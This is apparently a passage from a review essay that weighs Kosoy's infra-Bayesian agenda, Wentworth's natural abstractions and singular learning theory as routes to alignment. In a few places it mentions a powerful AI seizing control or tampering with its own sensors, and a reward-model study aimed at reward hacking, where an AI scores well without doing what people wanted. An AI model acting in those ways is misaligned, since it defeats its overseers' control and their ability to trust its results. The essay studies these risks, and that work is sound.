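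The balls are the most obviously artificial assumption, but probably the least worrying. Kosoy and Pathak say openly that they chose this case because it is tractable, and their hardness results show where the method stops working. The assumptions of restarts and known rewards matter more for alignment. If a powerful AI seizes control, there will be no next episode. A reward that depends on observations gives a capable AI a reason to seize its sensors, as in the diamond problem. Kosoy has worked on traps and on unobservable rewards separately, but the new theorems cover neither.

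The one attempt so far to build such an agent is also modest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests it on small problems without states. In one problem, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another does so with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the first arm sometimes gives a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of about 10. A Bayesian agent whose prior put the share of risky worlds at only 1% had a median regret of about 610, but one with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. When 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian's median regret was about 40, against 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior. Caution therefore helped only in comparison with a badly mistaken prior, and it greatly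 increased regret when most worlds were safe. Aryal and colleagues call the arm with the large loss a trap, but the agent can keep playing afterward, so the loss is not irreversible in Kosoy's sense.

### From regret bounds to an aligned AI

A learner with excellent regret bounds could still be pursuing a terrible goal. Kosoy's preferred proposal for choosing the goal is physicalist superimitation, which she later renamed computational superimitation. The AI would work out what its user wants and pursue it more effectively than the user could. For each of its hypotheses about the universe, it would:

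1. find all the agents that exist if the hypothesis is true;
2. pick out the user, and drop the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one;
3. infer what the user values, in the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is.

It would then choose the course of action with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, measuring utility in each by the values of the user it found there.

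The first step draws on infra-Bayesian physicalism, the subject of AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). This theory is meant to define which computations a universe is running. A second piece of mathematics would measure how much each computation behaves like an agent. The AI would identify the user as the agent with which it had the closest two-way causal contact when it was first switched on, such as someone reading its screen in front of its camera. It would imitate the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it would have no reason to change what they want.

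If all this worked, it would address the hard core of alignment. But in 2023 Kosoy described the proposal as "currently informal". It specifies what the AI should optimise, but not an algorithm that could do so on a real computer. She had proved some simple properties of the measure of agency. For example, AIXI's score is infinite, and no computable agent scores higher than the length of its own description plus a constant.

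Kosoy's plan for inferring the user's values depends on conjectures. Any behaviour is ideal for someone whose only wish is to behave that way, so behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants. Kosoy hopes to exclude such contrived explanations because they take about as long to write down as the behaviour itself. She conjectured that if AIXI behaves identically under two utility functions, the functions must be equivalent in a technical sense. She later noted that the conjecture was false as stated, though other versions might be true. Humans are a harder case because they often fail to get what they want. The AI can infer values almost perfectly only from an agent that is already close to ideal, and it could hardly improve on such an agent. With a less capable user, the AI's mistakes about what the user wants could outweigh the benefit of its greater ability.

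There is also no proof that the finished system would be aligned. Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it does approximately what would be best according to the user's values and starting beliefs. She has outlined why superimitation might meet this standard. The regret bounds would help by showing that a feasible learner can approach the specified behaviour, but existing bounds apply to far simpler worlds and to rewards that somebody has already defined.

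Kosoy does not rest the programme on this proposal, and she expects a theory of agents to help people analyse others too, including debate between AIs. She argues more generally that every fundamental question about agents matters for alignment. In her view, an AI that lacks some important aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity, while one that has an aspect nobody understands is probably misaligned, because few possible goals are aligned. This argument makes it too easy to count a problem as relevant. People may be able to direct an AI without understanding everything about how it learns, and the argument gives no way to tell which questions they could safely leave unanswered.

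### Must the theory come first?

A commenter on one of Abram Demski's short posts asked what infra-Bayesianism could contribute to AIs built from language models, and doubted that theorems about environments without traps had anything to do with making such an AI safe. An infra-Bayesian system that could compete with language models would probably be an ordinary system trained to be more cautious in unfamiliar situations. Few of the theorems would then carry over, and developers would mainly borrow the general idea of pessimism under uncertainty.

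Kosoy answered that she did not usually see a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI. She thought researchers needed to complete the theory of agents before they could be confident about which approaches were promising. She also declined to speculate in public about rough-and-ready uses of infra-Bayesianism, because she thought publishing such ideas could be dangerous. Withholding them may be prudent, but outsiders then cannot judge whether the theory would help with the AIs that companies build.

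The commenter doubted that anyone could "complete" such a theory, especially soon. Kosoy replied that she meant "complete" in the sense that information theory is complete, meaning that it exists and engineers can use it to design communication systems. She also compared it to computational complexity, where researchers can classify many problems even though the field's central conjectures remain unproved. She added that "create" would have been a better word than "complete".

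The history of information theory is better evidence that Kosoy's mathematics could guide engineers than that it could do so quickly. In 1948, Claude Shannon proved how much information a noisy channel can carry, which gave engineers a limit to aim for, but they didn't find practical codes that came close to it until the 1990s. Shannon also had an advantage that Kosoy lacks, because telephone and telegraph lines already existed and his model described them well. Kosoy's theory has to describe AIs more capable than any that exist, and she does not expect the right design to be a modified language model.

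### The verdict on Kosoy's programme

The selection claim is mostly wrong about the programme and partly right about its results. Kosoy drew up her list of problems by asking what AIXI gets wrong, and she had no ready method for several of them. She published questions about reinforcement learning and efficient computation before she and her colleagues had answers, and later returned to those questions. She also gives low priority to the theory of deep learning, partly because other academics already study it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable.

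However, the theorems have accumulated where learning theory already had good tools. A year after introducing infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy reported that she had spent most of that time on regret bounds for bandits and had made little progress on physicalism's open problems. She is also pessimistic about corrigibility, because she thinks it is not a very natural concept and so is hard to formalise and implement. That might be a good reason, but someone avoiding a problem because the mathematics was awkward would say the same thing. Kosoy describes her doctoral research and her alignment research as the same work, so her papers also have to satisfy learning theorists, who have no particular reason to care whether a bandit theorem helps to align an AI.

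The bearing claim fails against the programme as a whole, assuming the programme achieves all its aims. Soares reached a similar view. The claim has more force against the existing theorems. They address a real obstacle to proving guarantees about any real-world agent, but they would help an agent with bad goals just as much. According to Byrnes, Kosoy considers research on such guarantees equally relevant to making AI more capable. The value of this research for alignment depends on the work on inferring and specifying goals, which has produced far fewer results.

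The claim about pace is the strongest of the three. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her agenda would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time. Most of the work was still ahead. In the discussion under Demski's post, she thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained. She disagrees with Soares's view that extra researchers add little, because her agenda contains many well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that such problems still outnumbered the available researchers.

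AI may now supply some of the missing labour, as GPT-6 Astra did for Kosoy and Pathak. But they had defined the setting, proved a weaker bound and collected their notes before the model improved the result. Similar help could speed up the work on bandits considerably. Nobody has yet given an equally precise statement of the problem of identifying a user and inferring what that person values, and faster proofs will help much less with that problem until someone does.

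## Would natural abstractions help to direct an AI's goals if the theory succeeded?

Kosoy's proposed AI would work out for itself what its user wants. Wentworth hopes instead that people can look through an AI's concepts, find a suitable goal there, and connect it to the part of the AI that makes plans. In *The Plan* (2023), one of his yearly research plans, he calls the last step "retargeting the search". In the diamond problem, people would find the AI's concept of diamond and set the AI to pursue it.

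This can work only if the AI has that concept. Wentworth expects it to, because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of minds in the same environment end up with roughly the same concepts. His standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so a slightly imperfect measurement soon becomes useless for predicting individual molecules. After that, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box still help to predict the gas's behavior. A superintelligence with slightly imperfect instruments is in the same position as a human physicist, so both have a reason to think in terms of temperature.

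The argument is convincing for gases, but Wentworth needs something similar to hold for trees, people, and whatever else someone might want an AI to care about.

### What a natural latent is

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable Λ *natural* over two pieces of data, *X*₁ and *X*₂, if it meets two conditions:

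- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so that P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either piece of data is enough to work out Λ. In the approximate version, the uncertainty that remains about Λ after seeing only one piece, written H(Λ | *X*ᵢ), is at most some small number of bits ε.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. Each batch also gives a good estimate of the bias. For a fair coin, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016, and using both batches only reduces it to about 0.011.

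The bias still fails the strict redundancy condition, because no number of tosses reveals all of its decimal places. Wentworth and Lorell therefore calculate redundancy for the median toss, a coarser quantity that shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The two batches nearly always agree on this unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. But the majority fails mediation. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, which can't be predicted from knowing only that most tosses were heads.

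The example illustrates their first theorem, that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Anything the two batches share must come through the mediating variable, and a redundant variable can contain only what they share, since either batch is enough to work it out. The total error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a second, more compact proof.

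The second theorem is about translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable is also redundant, and therefore natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses. Only a natural variable gives her this guarantee, because Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his variable, and either satisfies mediation trivially. To be a function of Bob's variable in both cases, Alice's must be a function of *X*₁ and also of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition.

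### What the theorem leaves out

The same proof shows that the theorem requires little of Bob. If *X*₁ is a photograph of a diamond, Bob can meet the conditions by storing the photograph. The theorem then guarantees that someone could work out "diamond" from the photograph, but Bob may have no such concept. A reader of Wentworth's work similarly argued that if an AI predicts the world by simulating its physics, people could pick out the strawberries in the simulation, but they would be supplying most of the concept themselves.

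Aiming an AI therefore requires that the AI uses natural latents in its own thinking, that people can find them, and that there is a way to attach a goal to one. Nobody has proved any of these.

Wentworth and Lorell have an informal argument that AIs will use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that can pass only limited information from one part of itself to another has a reason to use it. It is also the largest redundant variable, which makes it useful to a system that must cope with losing some of its inputs. Wentworth hopes to prove a "grand theorem" showing that training tends to make certain structures inside a system match the natural abstractions in its environment.

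That theorem would also help people find the concepts. Interpretability researchers usually choose a unit of meaning in a network in advance, such as a single neuron, and then often find that one unit responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because they chose the unit for convenience instead of discovering it. But the existing theorems do not identify where in a network to look. There may also be a vast number of natural latents, most of them about things as unimportant to people as obscure microbes. One answer is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, which might help with sorting them.

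Some concepts may not be natural for an AI. A commenter on John Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* suggested that love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so an AI built differently might have no use for them. The concept of diamond does not depend on human minds in this way. Another reader pointed out that people often care about facts they cannot determine from ordinary sensors. In ARC's vault example, a thief can steal the diamond without changing the camera's picture.

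### Could anyone attach a goal to a concept?

A second commenter on the 2025 update thought that retargeting a mind to human values made no sense. The commenter believed that values are spread messily throughout a mind, and that replacing them with something precise would be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch.

A defender replied that people can already do something similar. They can say what they would do if they had quite different goals, and those plans are almost as good as their usual ones. The defender added that general problem-solvers repeatedly break problems into smaller ones and work on those, so the solving process must be easy to direct at new targets. Someone who could intervene in that process might be able to choose the target.

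The critic accepted this for about ten minutes of thinking, but not for a lifetime. The critic imagined a clever person alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies, and asked whether a small change to their brain at the start could make them spend much of that time on one particular problem in number theory. Sooner or later they would ask why they were working on it. Preventing that question would probably also damage their ability to ask which special cases are worth studying, which they need to solve the problem. After a few hours' thought, the critic became somewhat more hopeful about well-defined research problems, but still expected human values to be a much harder target.

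The argument relies on intuitions about people, and an AI might keep its goals and its planning more separate. Wentworth's plan depends on this separation, and a complete theory of abstraction would not establish it. He says the theory would still make interpretability much more powerful if AIs turn out to have no general search process to redirect. That would be valuable, but people would then need another way to control the AI's goals.

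### Criticisms and corrections

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique of Wentworth's earlier theory. They complained that its theorems barely covered approximate cases, that the theory didn't show that real minds would learn the abstractions it described, and that there had been very few experiments. Natural latents largely resolve the complaint about approximation, which Wentworth also considered the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics. In the coin example, for instance, the small errors lead to a small error in the conclusion.

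This holds only for errors in mediation and redundancy. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which Wentworth and Lorell posted in 2024, shows that its conclusion can fail when their predictions differ slightly. Suppose both predict the output of a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. On a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. But Alice has a natural latent containing all million bits and Bob has one containing nothing, and each satisfies the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

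Some readers did not think this was a fault in the theory, because a single experiment can rightly change how a scientist sees a whole system, and Alice and Bob do disagree about the channel. Wentworth and Lorell also found that one way to construct latents limits the difference, although their bound gets worse as the number of variables grows. The problem still matters for alignment, because an AI far more capable than people will not make the same predictions as they do. Wentworth thinks that another version of the theory, which weights explanations by simplicity as AIXI does, partly avoids the difficulty. A commenter objected that this version still seems to require both agents to see the same data.

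The second correction concerned two definitions of a natural latent. The looser, "stochastic" definition admits variables like the exact bias of the coin, since someone who has seen the first batch learns little more about the bias from the second. *Natural Latents* uses the stricter, "deterministic" definition. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with a comparable error. Such a proof would extend the translation theorem to many more cases. They announced one in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists".

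Two outsiders, Alfred Harwood and a collaborator, then found a counterexample to an earlier result that the proof relied on. At one point Wentworth and Lorell were more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". They published a new proof in August 2026. The theorems in *Natural Latents* never depended on the faulty step, but for a year it was unclear how widely they applied.

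### Do neural networks share concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell begin their paper with evidence that minds share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the possible meanings beforehand. Researchers have found many human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes merge separate networks into one working network. Wentworth and Lorell also cite a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

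In the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 essay, one commenter who is usually critical of agent foundations made an exception for natural abstractions because of this research. The commenter cited a follow-up experiment in which networks remained similar to each other on data unlike their training data, which suggests that the similarity is more than superficial.

Another commenter replied that people use "natural abstraction hypothesis" for two different claims. The weaker claim is that the physical world has good summaries, like the temperature of a gas. The stronger one is that an advanced AI will rely on those summaries so heavily that people can use them to redirect its planning. The commenter found the weaker claim plausible and the stronger one extremely unlikely.

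The distinction matters because two networks could agree on which pictures resemble each other without either containing a separate component for "dog" that someone could find and use. The evidence may not even establish the weaker claim. Another critic pointed out that today's networks all learn from photographs, text and code that people produced, and have similar built-in biases. They may be converging on the human view of the world, and networks trained on data from very different scales might converge on something else. That would be less of a problem for alignment than for the general theory, since people want AIs to share human concepts. But there would be less reason to expect the similarity to last once an AI learns from its own experiments and instruments.

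Wentworth's own experiments have had mixed results. He looked for natural abstractions in a small network trained on images of handwritten digits, and judged that this worked quite well. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would let users do things like move one person's head by changing natural latents inside a larger image generator. It did not work very well. Wentworth later said that it had succeeded about as much as the digits experiment, but that they had set a much higher standard. They had deliberately tried the quickest and crudest method at every step, so they learned little about the theory from the failure, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

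### Did Wentworth follow his own rule?

Wentworth, who accuses most alignment researchers of avoiding the hard problems, chooses his own by looking for *robust bottlenecks*, meaning subproblems that block many different plans. Someone trying to invent a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which design would work, but fast prototyping and better ways to see electric fields would have helped with almost any design. Wentworth reasons that a problem common to all the plans he can imagine is also likely to arise in plans he has not thought of.

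He argues that abstraction is such a problem. Interpretability researchers need to know what a concept is inside a network. Agent foundations researchers who study agents that copy themselves need to define what counts as a copy, and he thinks this is perhaps 80% of their problem. He thinks even moral philosophy is mostly working out exactly what people mean by their concepts.

This rule favours very general questions, because almost any plan involves concepts. A general question is a bottleneck only if a plan cannot succeed until someone answers it. Wentworth himself puts the chance of "alignment by default", in which AIs learn human concepts and ordinary training happens to point them at the right ones, at roughly 10%. That outcome requires the natural abstraction hypothesis to be true or nearly true, but doesn't require anyone to understand why.

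Wentworth seems to have sought out hard problems. A commenter on the 2022 instalment of *The Plan* observed that he does not usually plan with the aim of making things easier. He had once focused on human values because he thought they were strictly harder than corrigibility, and that solving them would therefore solve both. He similarly advises other researchers that if a part of the problem looks fairly solvable, it is probably not one of the hard parts.

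The 2025 update is better evidence because it describes what he did after getting results. Natural latents had given him clean theorems, and he could have kept proving more. He and Lorell continued some of that work, but they moved their main effort to finding what he calls the next foothold. The update lists what natural latents do not explain, including how a mind should represent the information they contain and what laws connect high-level quantities such as pressure and temperature. It describes the question of how a network comes to represent its environment as "wide open".

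Some evidence does support the streetlighting charge. Before announcing the faulty proof, Wentworth and Lorell had spent most of four months trying to connect the two definitions of a natural latent. This was a tidy mathematical question, though they expected nearly all their later work to build on the answer. A reader who congratulated them admitted being unexcited by the earlier results, which seemed mainly to shore up the foundations. In 2022 Wentworth noted that theory was advancing faster than he had expected and practice more slowly, and that this could be a warning sign that theory was losing touch with reality.

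His choice of examples is more open to criticism. A few numbers summarise everything useful about gases or coins, and most things people care about are not obviously like that. One commenter on the 2025 update accused him of moving straight from a few examples to a general theory, and of treating very different things alike, such as a particular tree and the concept of a tree. Another compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy, since both may depend on many separate ideas. A third reader, responding to his advice on choosing projects, warned that researchers who formalise whatever is easy to formalise may gradually come to believe that nothing else exists.

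### How the three claims fare

The bearing claim is wrong about the programme as a whole. A successful theory of abstraction would show people how to find an AI's concept of diamond, a problem MIRI called ontology identification. Soares also thought success would solve a big part of the problem, although he doubted the hypothesis behind it. The claim is partly right about the present theorems, which guarantee that a translation exists but don't show that the AI uses the concept or that anyone can find it. Even a finished theory would not settle whether people could direct the AI's goals at the concept.

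The selection claim has little support as a description of Wentworth's main question. He chose the question because he thought many plans depended on it, and he changed direction when the easier results no longer seemed to lead to the harder ones. Tractability has influenced his examples and some of the theorems more, as the gas and the coin suggest.

The pace claim is hard to answer. *Natural abstractions*, a survey entry on the field, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on it full-time. At the end of 2024 Wentworth thought he and Lorell would need to work three to four times faster to be roughly on track, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He expected to have about ten years if the excitement over new reasoning models was overblown, and two to three if it was not. He leaned towards the longer estimate, which came with a prediction of an "AI winter" within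 a year or so, but two years later none has come. AI may speed up the research, but Wentworth expects human understanding to remain the main limit, because people will still have to tell real progress from work that only looks like it.

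## Do singular learning theory and computational mechanics answer the questions alignment needs answered?

Singular learning theory and computational mechanics have been tested more on working AI systems than Kosoy's or Wentworth's theories have. But both could be right about neural networks and still help little in aligning them.

### How singular learning theory measures slack

A network's loss measures how badly it does on its training task. Many settings of the parameters give the same behaviour, so someone could change a trained network's parameters in certain ways without raising the loss. Singular learning theory measures this slack with the *learning coefficient*, λ.

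Suppose two models each have one parameter, *w*, and work best when *w* is 0. The first has a loss of *w*², so its loss stays below ε over a range of *w* that is 2ε^(1/2) wide. The second has a loss of *w*⁴, so its range is 2ε^(1/4) wide. At ε = 0.0001 the widths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the second range is ten times as wide. λ is the power of ε, 1/2 for the first model and 1/4 for the second, so a lower λ means that a wider range of settings keeps the loss low.

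With more than one parameter, we measure the region's volume instead of its width. Each parameter that has its own squared term in the loss, such as *w*², adds 1/2 to λ, and a parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. Parameters can also compensate for each other. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², λ is only 1/2 despite the two parameters, because lowering *v* by the same amount cancels any increase in *u*.

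Singular learning theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are the possible settings of the parameters. After *n* examples, ignoring smaller terms, it favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of *nL* + λ log *n*, where *L* is the solution's loss per example. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 5, while a more complicated one has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 15. After 1,000 examples the totals are about 55 and 114, so the learner favours the simple solution. After 100,000 they are about 2,058 and 1,173, so the learner favours the complicated one. The switch comes at about 9,100 examples. Researchers call it a phase transition, by analogy with freezing, and hope that such switches explain why networks sometimes acquire an ability suddenly.

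λ also affects how well the learner does on new examples from the same source as its training data. With enough data, its expected loss on these is approximately

*G*(*n*) = *L*₀ + (λ + ν)/*n*

Here *L*₀ is roughly the loss of the solution. The "singular fluctuation", ν, roughly measures how much performance varies among the parameter settings that still fit the data. If λ + ν is 50, the second part of the formula adds 0.05 to the loss after 1,000 examples and 0.005 after 10,000.

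### Does the theory explain why networks generalise?

Fitting a polynomial with 500,000 adjustable coefficients to 50,000 data points would normally give terrible predictions for new points. Yet a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, recognises new digits well. Joar Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that singular learning theory had not explained this difference, though some readers thought it had. The usual explanation is that networks favour simple functions. The theory shows that its idealised learner favours solutions with a low λ, but these need not be simple.

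Skalse's counterexample is a learner that multiplies its 15 parameters together in groups to make the coefficients of a polynomial:

*f*(*x*) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃*x* + θ₄θ₅θ₆*x*² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀*x*³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅*x*⁴

The learner is given a single data point, where *x* and *f*(*x*) are both 1. The constant function 1 and *x*⁴ both fit it. Most people would guess the constant. Skalse claimed that *x*⁴ has the lowest λ, because so many of the parameters can change without changing the function, and that the theory therefore favours the more complicated answer.

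Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has led work applying the theory to alignment, wasn't sure that *x*⁴ had the lowest λ. In fact, if the inputs are spread out instead of all being 1, λ is 5/2 for both the constant and *x*⁴. Matching either function fixes all five coefficients, and each coefficient adds 1/2 no matter how many parameters go into it.

A smaller learner, *f*(*x*) = *s*³ + *tx*⁴, is a correct example of Skalse's point. If the right answer is *x*⁴, then *s* should be 0, and because *s* is cubed, small errors in it raise the loss only as *s*⁶. This adds 1/6 to λ, and *t* adds 1/2, for a total of 2/3. If the right answer is the constant 1, each parameter adds 1/2 and λ is 1, so *x*⁴ is simpler than a constant by this measure.

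Murfet agreed that examples of this kind exist. He explained that λ measures how easily a particular learner can refine an answer that is already nearly right, which depends on how that learner represents functions. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can generalise well. But he agreed that it was far from explaining why neural networks, out of all such models, do so, because it contains very little that is specific to neural networks. It only replaces that question with the question of why networks trained on natural data have low values of *L*₀, λ and ν.

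Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better. He considered the new puzzle a real advance, but thought it more promising to study which functions a network with random parameters tends to produce. Murfet conceded that introductions to the theory had misled some people. He thought its value lay in understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges inside networks during training, and Skalse agreed that it might well help there.

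One commenter tried to fill the gap with an example in which a network with three neurons generates the data and a network with four learns from them. The spare neuron gives the learner extra slack, so λ is lower than if the data had needed all four. Simple data would then be easier for networks to learn, provided that "simple" means "producible by a small network". Skalse answered that this amounts to assuming the world suits neural networks, which is much of what a theory needs to explain.

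Their exchange is a good model for testing the bearing claim because both men accepted the theorems, stated the question they wanted answered, and checked whether the theorems answered it. Alignment also requires answering the harder question of what an AI would do in situations far outside training, where Soares's sharp left turn would happen. *G*(*n*) describes performance on new examples from the same source as the training data. A theory could fully explain why networks recognise new digits without helping to predict an AI's behaviour in those unfamiliar situations.

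### Choosing between solutions that both fit the data

Researchers in singular learning theory have since moved towards this harder question. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can do equally well in training but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on other data. Tests that resemble the training data will not tell them apart. The paper calls for a theory of how the training data determine which kind of network emerges.

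In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet tested such a theory on a toy problem. They worked at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether sequences of brackets are properly nested, as in "(())". They left out of the training data every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore fit the data either by checking the nesting or by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned.

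Networks trained on the ordinary data judged 31% of the omitted sequences correctly on average, and most of them had learned to count. Wang and Murfet tried to shift this figure by adding examples that would raise λ more for one rule than for the other, since the idealised learner avoids a high λ. They trained 100 networks on each version of the data. One version added sequences that were properly nested except for two surplus closing brackets at the end, which should have raised λ more for the nesting rule. All 100 networks learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted sequences fell to 0.4%. Another version added sequences with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and average accuracy rose to 49.7%. Both rules classify every added example the same way, so the researchers never showed the networks which rule they wanted.

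The first change worked for the predicted reason. The second also worked, but Wang and Murfet had expected the nearly equal sequences to raise λ for counting, and instead λ fell for both rules, and fell further for nesting. The theory therefore helped them find a useful intervention, but its explanation of why the intervention worked was wrong.

Two very different solutions to the bracket problem do equally well in training, as in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A way to make training favor ARC's translator, the reporter that reveals what the AI knows, would be progress on the hard core of alignment. But Wang and Murfet could use the omitted sequences to sort earlier networks by the rule they had learned, and then see which examples affected each kind. In ELK, nobody has a reporter known to be a translator, and people cannot sort reporters by asking questions whose answers they don't know.

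### From brackets to a reward model

Eight months later, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with nine billion parameters. A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train a language model. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, even when a shorter one is better.

The team had 74,508 training examples, each with a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. They estimated how giving each example more weight would affect the bias. Retraining the model thousands of times would have taken far too much compute, so they sampled parameter settings close to the trained ones. If the settings that do better on a particular example also tend to do better on test questions whose correct answer is the plainer one, that example deserves more weight. The team calculated a weight for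 every example and retrained the model once with all of them. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those examples they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

Accuracy on questions where style favours the wrong answer rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five training runs. Accuracy where style favours the right answer fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. There was a serious side effect on test questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where a good reward model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Accuracy on the easiest of these comparisons fell by 44 points. The team traced the problem to 2,112 training examples in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Resetting the weights of those examples to normal reduced the fall to 13 points.

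This result is practical but not yet impressive by ordinary engineering standards. Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours of processing on B200 chips. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished model, needs no retraining and has raised a different reward model's score by up to 13.2 points. The best model Wang and colleagues list scores 93.5% on the questions where style is misleading, after its developers trained it on a far larger and carefully selected set of examples. On the other hand, weights from the nine-billion-parameter model also worked on models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family. If this holds more widely, researchers could calculate the weights on a small model and use them on a large one. The weights helped much less with a model from another family.

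Wang and colleagues see work on style bias as a step towards controlling reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what people wanted. They admit that reward hacking will be harder to specify. A benchmark can vary an answer's style while keeping its content fixed, but flattery and reward hacking are harder to separate from real quality.

### How much credit does the theory deserve?

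The success of the reward-model experiment is weaker evidence for singular learning theory than it may seem, because the theory predicts the effect of very small changes in the weights and the experiment made large ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found by experiment that the method is useful for changes this large, and that this does not follow from the theory. They also have little theoretical control over how well their samples represent the region around the trained model.

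*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a sampling problem in estimating λ for Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The study comes from UCLA, outside the main group of researchers. The standard method moved each parameter by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model's surroundings. Keeping the samples close enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected only the assumptions built into the procedure. Timaeus had earlier reported that scaling its techniques to billions of parameters had eliminated its main concerns about tractability.

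Ji and colleagues then used a more careful measurement. They identified the components that match brackets by removing each component's output and checking how the model's predictions changed. Then they measured how steeply the loss rises around the parameters of all 144 components, at 154 points during training. If the theory is useful for interpretability, a component should become more tightly constrained as the task comes to depend on it more. Changes in the two quantities were correlated, with a median correlation of 0.51. But this was largely a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weaker evidence about what any particular component does. This steepness is also a standard statistical quantity that people can use without singular learning theory.

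Vaintrob makes a similar complaint in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*. He likes the theory as a model of Bayesian learning, but objects when researchers find an interesting measurement and assume that the theory's geometry explains it. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the theory's predictions become exact with unlimited data, but the errors could be enormous in a large network with a realistic amount of data. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested several predictions in small models and found that some held while other results deviated from the theory.

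Murfet says experiments have to decide whether the approximations are good enough. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), he described a language model with three million parameters whose training went through four or five distinct stages, mostly invisible in its loss. He also said it was unclear whether phase transitions matter in very large models. Another gap is that the theory is about Bayesian learners, but real networks learn by gradient descent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the link between the theory and stages in ordinary training as conjectural.

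### What a network believes about its world

Computational mechanics starts from the process that produces the data. Suppose a machine has a hidden state, either A or B. In state A it prints a 1 with probability 0.9, and in state B with probability 0.1. After each symbol it changes state with probability 0.2. An observer who initially considers both states equally likely and then sees a 1 should be 90% confident that the machine was in state A. Since the machine may have changed state after printing, the chance that it is in state A now is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The observer can forget everything else, because this number contains all the past information that helps predict future symbols.

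With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The point moves as each symbol arrives, and for some machines the points it can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory therefore predicts the precise shape formed by the beliefs an ideal predictor must track.

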